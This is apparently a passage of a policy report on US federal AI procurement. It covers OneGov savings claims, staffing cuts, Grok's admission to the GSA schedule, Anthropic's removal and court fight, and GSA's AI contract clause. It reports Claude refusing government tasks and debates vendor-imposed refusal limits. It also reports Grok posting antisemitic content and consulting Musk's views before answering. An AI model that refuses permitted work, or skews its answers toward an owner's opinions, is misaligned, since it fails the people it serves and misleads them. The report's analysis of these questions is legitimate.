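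In September 2026, GSA put OneGov's total savings at nearly $1.7 billion. It attributed $1.4 billion of that to AI tools for 3.5 million employees, which works out to $400 per employee.

GSA has not published the method behind this figure, though its OneGov site describes how it uses spending data and market research to judge whether a price is fair. The most natural method would be to multiply the number of people with access by a commercial price. Comparable tools cost $20 to $35 per user per month, or $240 to $420 a year, so $400 is close to what GSA would get if it assumed a nearly full-price licence for everyone with access. At OpenAI's usual government licence fee of $15 a month, $1.4 billion would buy 7.8 million year-long licences, more than twice the number of employees with access. GSA may also have counted some people more than once, since agencies such as OPM offer several tools.

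A discount from the list price only saves money that an agency would otherwise have spent. Agencies would not have bought full-price licences for 3.5 million people, many of whom have never used the tools. As a rough illustration, if agencies would otherwise have bought licences for a quarter of those employees at $400 each, the saving would be $350 million. The figure leaves out the cost of connecting the tools to agency systems and training people to use them. Responding to a similar criticism, former GSA administrator Emily Murphy said agencies would have to pay for integration even if they had bought the licence at full price.

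The estimated savings have also risen quickly. *Mike Lynch* (Edwards, 2026), a report on remarks by GSA's deputy administrator, put them at $1.2 billion in mid-July. Four weeks later, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026) put them at more than $1.6 billion. Agencies often buy heavily before the fiscal year ends in September, which could explain part of the increase. GSA could also have changed its method or updated an old number.

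### Can the tools make up for the staff cuts?

The administration expected AI to help make up for staff losses as well as save on licences. In August 2025 Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told the news site Nextgov/FCW that the government was "100%" looking to AI for this. He called it "the number one thing" that would help with the shortages, as Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says* (2025) reports. He wanted AI to take over repetitive work and gather the information people need for decisions.

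GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that about 134,000 federal employees left in the first half of 2025, while agencies hired 66,000. Another 144,000 had agreed to leave by the end of the year. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) puts the overall reduction at about 250,000.

The State Department's estimate of two hours saved is 5% of a 40-hour week. If two million civilian employees each saved that much, the total would equal the working time of 100,000 people, less than half of the number lost. This overstates what a chatbot could replace, because not everyone uses the tools and a few spare minutes a day cannot staff a call centre. However, the figure may be too low for agents that complete whole tasks, which could save far more time than a chatbot.

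Agencies lost expertise as well as staff hours. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who worked in the Biden administration, told Nextgov/FCW that firing people with expertise and then using AI "to replace their years of knowledge" does not work. Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, a good-government group, supported wider use of AI but said it could not replace the civil service.

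Checking AI's work takes staff too. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the Agriculture Department, said at an October 2026 event that keeping a person in the loop had become "untenable" because his agency no longer had the resources. He would let AI agents work and report back, with minimal access and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun. Rojas's plan may be sensible for routine work that software can verify, but it is much riskier for decisions about a person's benefits, where a mistake may go unnoticed until it has done harm.

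The cuts also removed many of the people who could have introduced AI well. Brookings found agencies had hired AI specialists in 2024, often on probationary terms that made them easy to dismiss a few months later. It also argues that presenting AI as a way to cut jobs gave the remaining staff a reason to resist it.

Agencies have since begun to rebuild their technical staff. A Treasury unit promoting AI was recruiting IT professionals again in November 2026, according to FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (2026). The administration also created the US Tech Force, which brings in engineers for two years. FedScoop reported the same month that the program had 500 engineers, about half its initial goal.

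## How xAI was admitted and Anthropic was removed and restored

In August 2025, the White House reportedly told GSA to offer Grok. Six months later, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and GSA removed it the same day. Claude returned after five weeks because a court intervened. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court in late November 2026.

### How Grok got onto the schedule

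On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said a change to the bot's instructions had made Grok echo extremist posts by users for about 16 hours. Six days after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

GSA was more hesitant. Wired reported in August that the agency had planned to offer Grok alongside the other models but dropped it, and that GSA employees believed the July posts were the reason. Later that month, Wired published an internal email in which Josh Gruenbaum, then GSA's purchasing chief, told staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the schedule as soon as possible. Grok soon appeared on GSA's shopping site. On 25 September, GSA announced the $0.42 price, which covers 18 months and includes help from xAI's engineers. In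 the announcement, Musk thanked Trump and his administration.

Senator Elizabeth Warren had already objected to xAI's Pentagon contract. She cited Grok's offensive output and the access to government data that Musk had gained while leading DOGE. The Pentagon told reporters that several companies' models had produced questionable output and that the risk did not justify excluding xAI from a prototype project. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and its allies asked OMB to bar Grok from federal use, arguing that it did not meet the president's standard for AI. They repeated the request in early 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent.

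That standard comes from Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Trump signed in July 2025. It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the first, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments, and a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma.

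Grok fell short of both principles that July. Besides the antisemitic posts, users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had inferred that it should do this, and the company changed the model's instructions. The order's neutrality rule is a poor test for such cases because it depends on the developer's intent, and a company can describe a biased answer as a malfunction.

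### Contacts and influence

Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election and led DOGE until May 2025. But he and Trump fell out publicly in June, and they had not visibly reconciled by the time of Gruenbaum's email. The email is good evidence that the White House intervened for xAI, but it doesn't show that Musk asked for this. The White House may simply have wanted every major American model on the schedule.

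Other AI companies had political contacts too. Google and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, each gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in September 2025, the month after OpenAI's $1 offer. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation, which the administration mostly opposed. None of these payments is known to have affected a OneGov deal. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic joined the schedule on the same day, on similar terms, despite their different relations with the White House.

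### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. These models refuse fewer requests involving classified material. Claude for Government, which civilian agencies use, is a separate product. In July, Anthropic, Google and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had won one in June.

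Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that called for models it could put to "any lawful use", free of the vendor's own restrictions. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that on 26 February, after months of negotiation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not agree "in good conscience".

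Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful military operations its product may support. It also had practical complaints. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation already under way.

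### The ban

On 27 February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that needed to phase it out up to six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence.

GSA removed Claude from USAi and the schedule the same day. GSA administrator Edward Forst said the agency rejected "attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security". Gruenbaum announced that the $1 deal was over, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*. The dispute was about military use, but the ban also affected civilian work, such as coding at a national laboratory and drafting at HHS, which had given Claude to all its staff in December.

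The State Department, the Treasury and HHS began dropping Claude within days. HHS told Nextgov/FCW that staff could still use ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive*. Having several cheap products available made the ban easier to carry out. The FDA also began moving its assistant, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini.

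### The injunction and Claude's return

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The San Francisco case challenged Trump's directive, Hegseth's order to contractors, and a designation under a law that protects the defence industrial base. The Washington case challenged a second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers government purchasing more broadly.

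On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction suspending all three measures before her while the case continued. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove the government had illegally retaliated against it for its speech, according to internetcases' *Court blocks federal crackdown on Anthropic*. Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and retired military leaders had supported the company. Lin (2026) specified that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could lawfully switch to another supplier.

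She delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could appeal. On 3 April, the day after the delay ended, GSA restored Claude to the schedule and to its own services. Civilian agencies started buying it again. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026), the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude through Carahsoft in May and July, and the Energy Department's chief IT official said "everybody wants" it.

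### Two courts disagree

Lin made her ruling permanent on 27 August. She concluded that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports, and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. She called the government's record "slim" in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She also noted that the government had used Mythos, another Anthropic model, while calling the company a security risk. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, reportedly used it.

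On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the second designation, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He sided with Hegseth, who had warned that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

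Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Supply-chain laws mainly defend against hidden threats, such as a supplier that secretly works for a foreign government. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else.

The two rulings are partly compatible because the appeals court considered only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own systems and those of its contractors. The government-wide ban, the part that affected OneGov, remains blocked, so Anthropic can sell to HHS but not to the military.

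On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). The company argues that the ruling exposes any American business to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

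Officials have also sent conflicting signals. In early September, after appearing on stage with one of Anthropic's founders, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the company and the government were "in tune together". A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, posted that Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk.

### HHS's no-bid award and the new deal

On 19 October, HHS announced that it planned to give Anthropic a contract without competition, so that staff could keep using Claude after the $1 offer ended on 31 October. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs for chat, drafting, summarisation, data analysis and administrative controls.

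ChatGPT and Gemini can do all of these things, and HHS had directed staff to them in February. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about dependence on the $1 deals, called the notice an apparent admission that HHS now depended on Claude. She said avoiding the trouble of switching was "not a normal justification" for skipping competition.

HHS had a reasonable case for a short extension. It was planning a competition that could give contracts to several companies, and staff moved off Claude might have had to move back a few months later. But HHS had known since the previous year that the offer would expire, so it had time to hold the competition sooner.

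On 27 October, eight months after removing Anthropic, GSA announced a new OneGov agreement with the company that included a discount on tokens. The agreement set a price for HHS to continue using Claude, but it did not justify choosing Claude without considering competitors.

### The GSA AI clause

GSA also wanted to settle by contract what AI vendors could refuse to do. On 6 March 2026, a week after it removed Claude, it published a draft clause for schedule contracts involving AI. The main provisions of the draft were:

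- **Any lawful use.** Vendors would have to license their systems for any lawful government purpose. They could not refuse a request because of their own discretionary policies, though they would not have to retrain a model to remove its refusals.
- **No training on government data.** Vendors could not use government data to improve models for other customers or to guide their own business decisions. The definition covered prompts and answers as well as logs and other records of use.
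- **Portability.** Agencies would be able to export their data in open formats and rebuild it in another company's system. Vendors would also have to let agencies try a major new model for 30 days before withdrawing the old one.
- **Neutrality.** Vendors would have to make commercial efforts to follow the "unbiased AI principles" from Trump's order. The government could test models with its own undisclosed methods and suspend those that failed. If it terminated a contract for this reason, the vendor would pay the cost of removing the system.
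- **Precedence.** The clause would override a vendor's own terms on AI, including terms the government had already accepted, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

The draft also banned foreign AI components and made the contractor responsible for its suppliers' compliance. A small contractor that builds a document tool on Claude would therefore be responsible for Anthropic's compliance, which it cannot control.

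Tillipman warned that the draft's ban on refusals could conflict with its requirement for truthful answers. Some models decline medical or legal questions because they might answer them wrongly, and the draft did not settle who would pay if a vendor removed such a safeguard and an agency relied on a false answer. She supported limits on data use but found the line between protected data and ordinary technical records unclear. A vendor needs to know how often its service crashes, but a record of what officials ask and which answers they reject could reveal an agency's plans and help the vendor win its next contract.

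GSA revised the text and published it as a proposed rule in June. The proposal received more than 75 comments, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Nvidia objected that publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would face duties they could not fulfil, since they may have no dealings with the government and never see its data. Palantir, which supplies platforms that run other companies' models, objected that it would be responsible for models it did not make, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

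GSA issued a third version around the end of September. Agencies could use it in new contracts immediately and had to use it from 19 October, while the formal rulemaking continued. GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and instead required vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Vendors must still provide documents about the principles on request, and the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". GSA also defined the usage data that vendors must protect, in terms close to a test Tillipman proposed in July.

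Tillipman said "Hallelujah" about the change on neutrality in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought the shorter clause left less room for political abuse, but that an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, worried that officials could call almost any content they disliked "ideological". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but said some terms could still deter companies from selling to the government.

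Anthropic's new OneGov deal came eight days after the clause became mandatory for new contracts. It isn't clear whether the clause applies to that deal, because GSA usually creates OneGov offers by changing a reseller's existing contract.

### Should vendors be able to set limits?

Vendor limits can prevent harm that the law does not. Legislators wrote most surveillance law before AI could easily search and combine records on millions of people, so a use can be lawful but dangerous. Vendors also know their models' weaknesses better than most buyers do. Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage other companies from speaking frankly with the government about appropriate uses. This matters most in national security, where the public sees little of what happens.

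However, voters cannot remove a company's executives. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the military faces too much uncertainty when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over its lawful uses. This objection becomes stronger as agencies come to depend on a product, because a limit they could easily avoid with four suppliers becomes a serious constraint with only one.

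An AI product may still have limits after they are removed from the contract. *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* (Tillipman, 2026) examines OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which permits any lawful use under existing legal authorities. OpenAI still runs the model on its own cloud and controls its safety systems. Those systems could restrict the military more than Anthropic's written terms would have, and with written limits an agency at least knows what it is buying.

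The Pentagon had good reason to want a supplier that would accept its terms, and it had others to choose from. That reason does not apply to the government-wide ban, because neither of Anthropic's limits prevented routine work such as a health official summarising a document.
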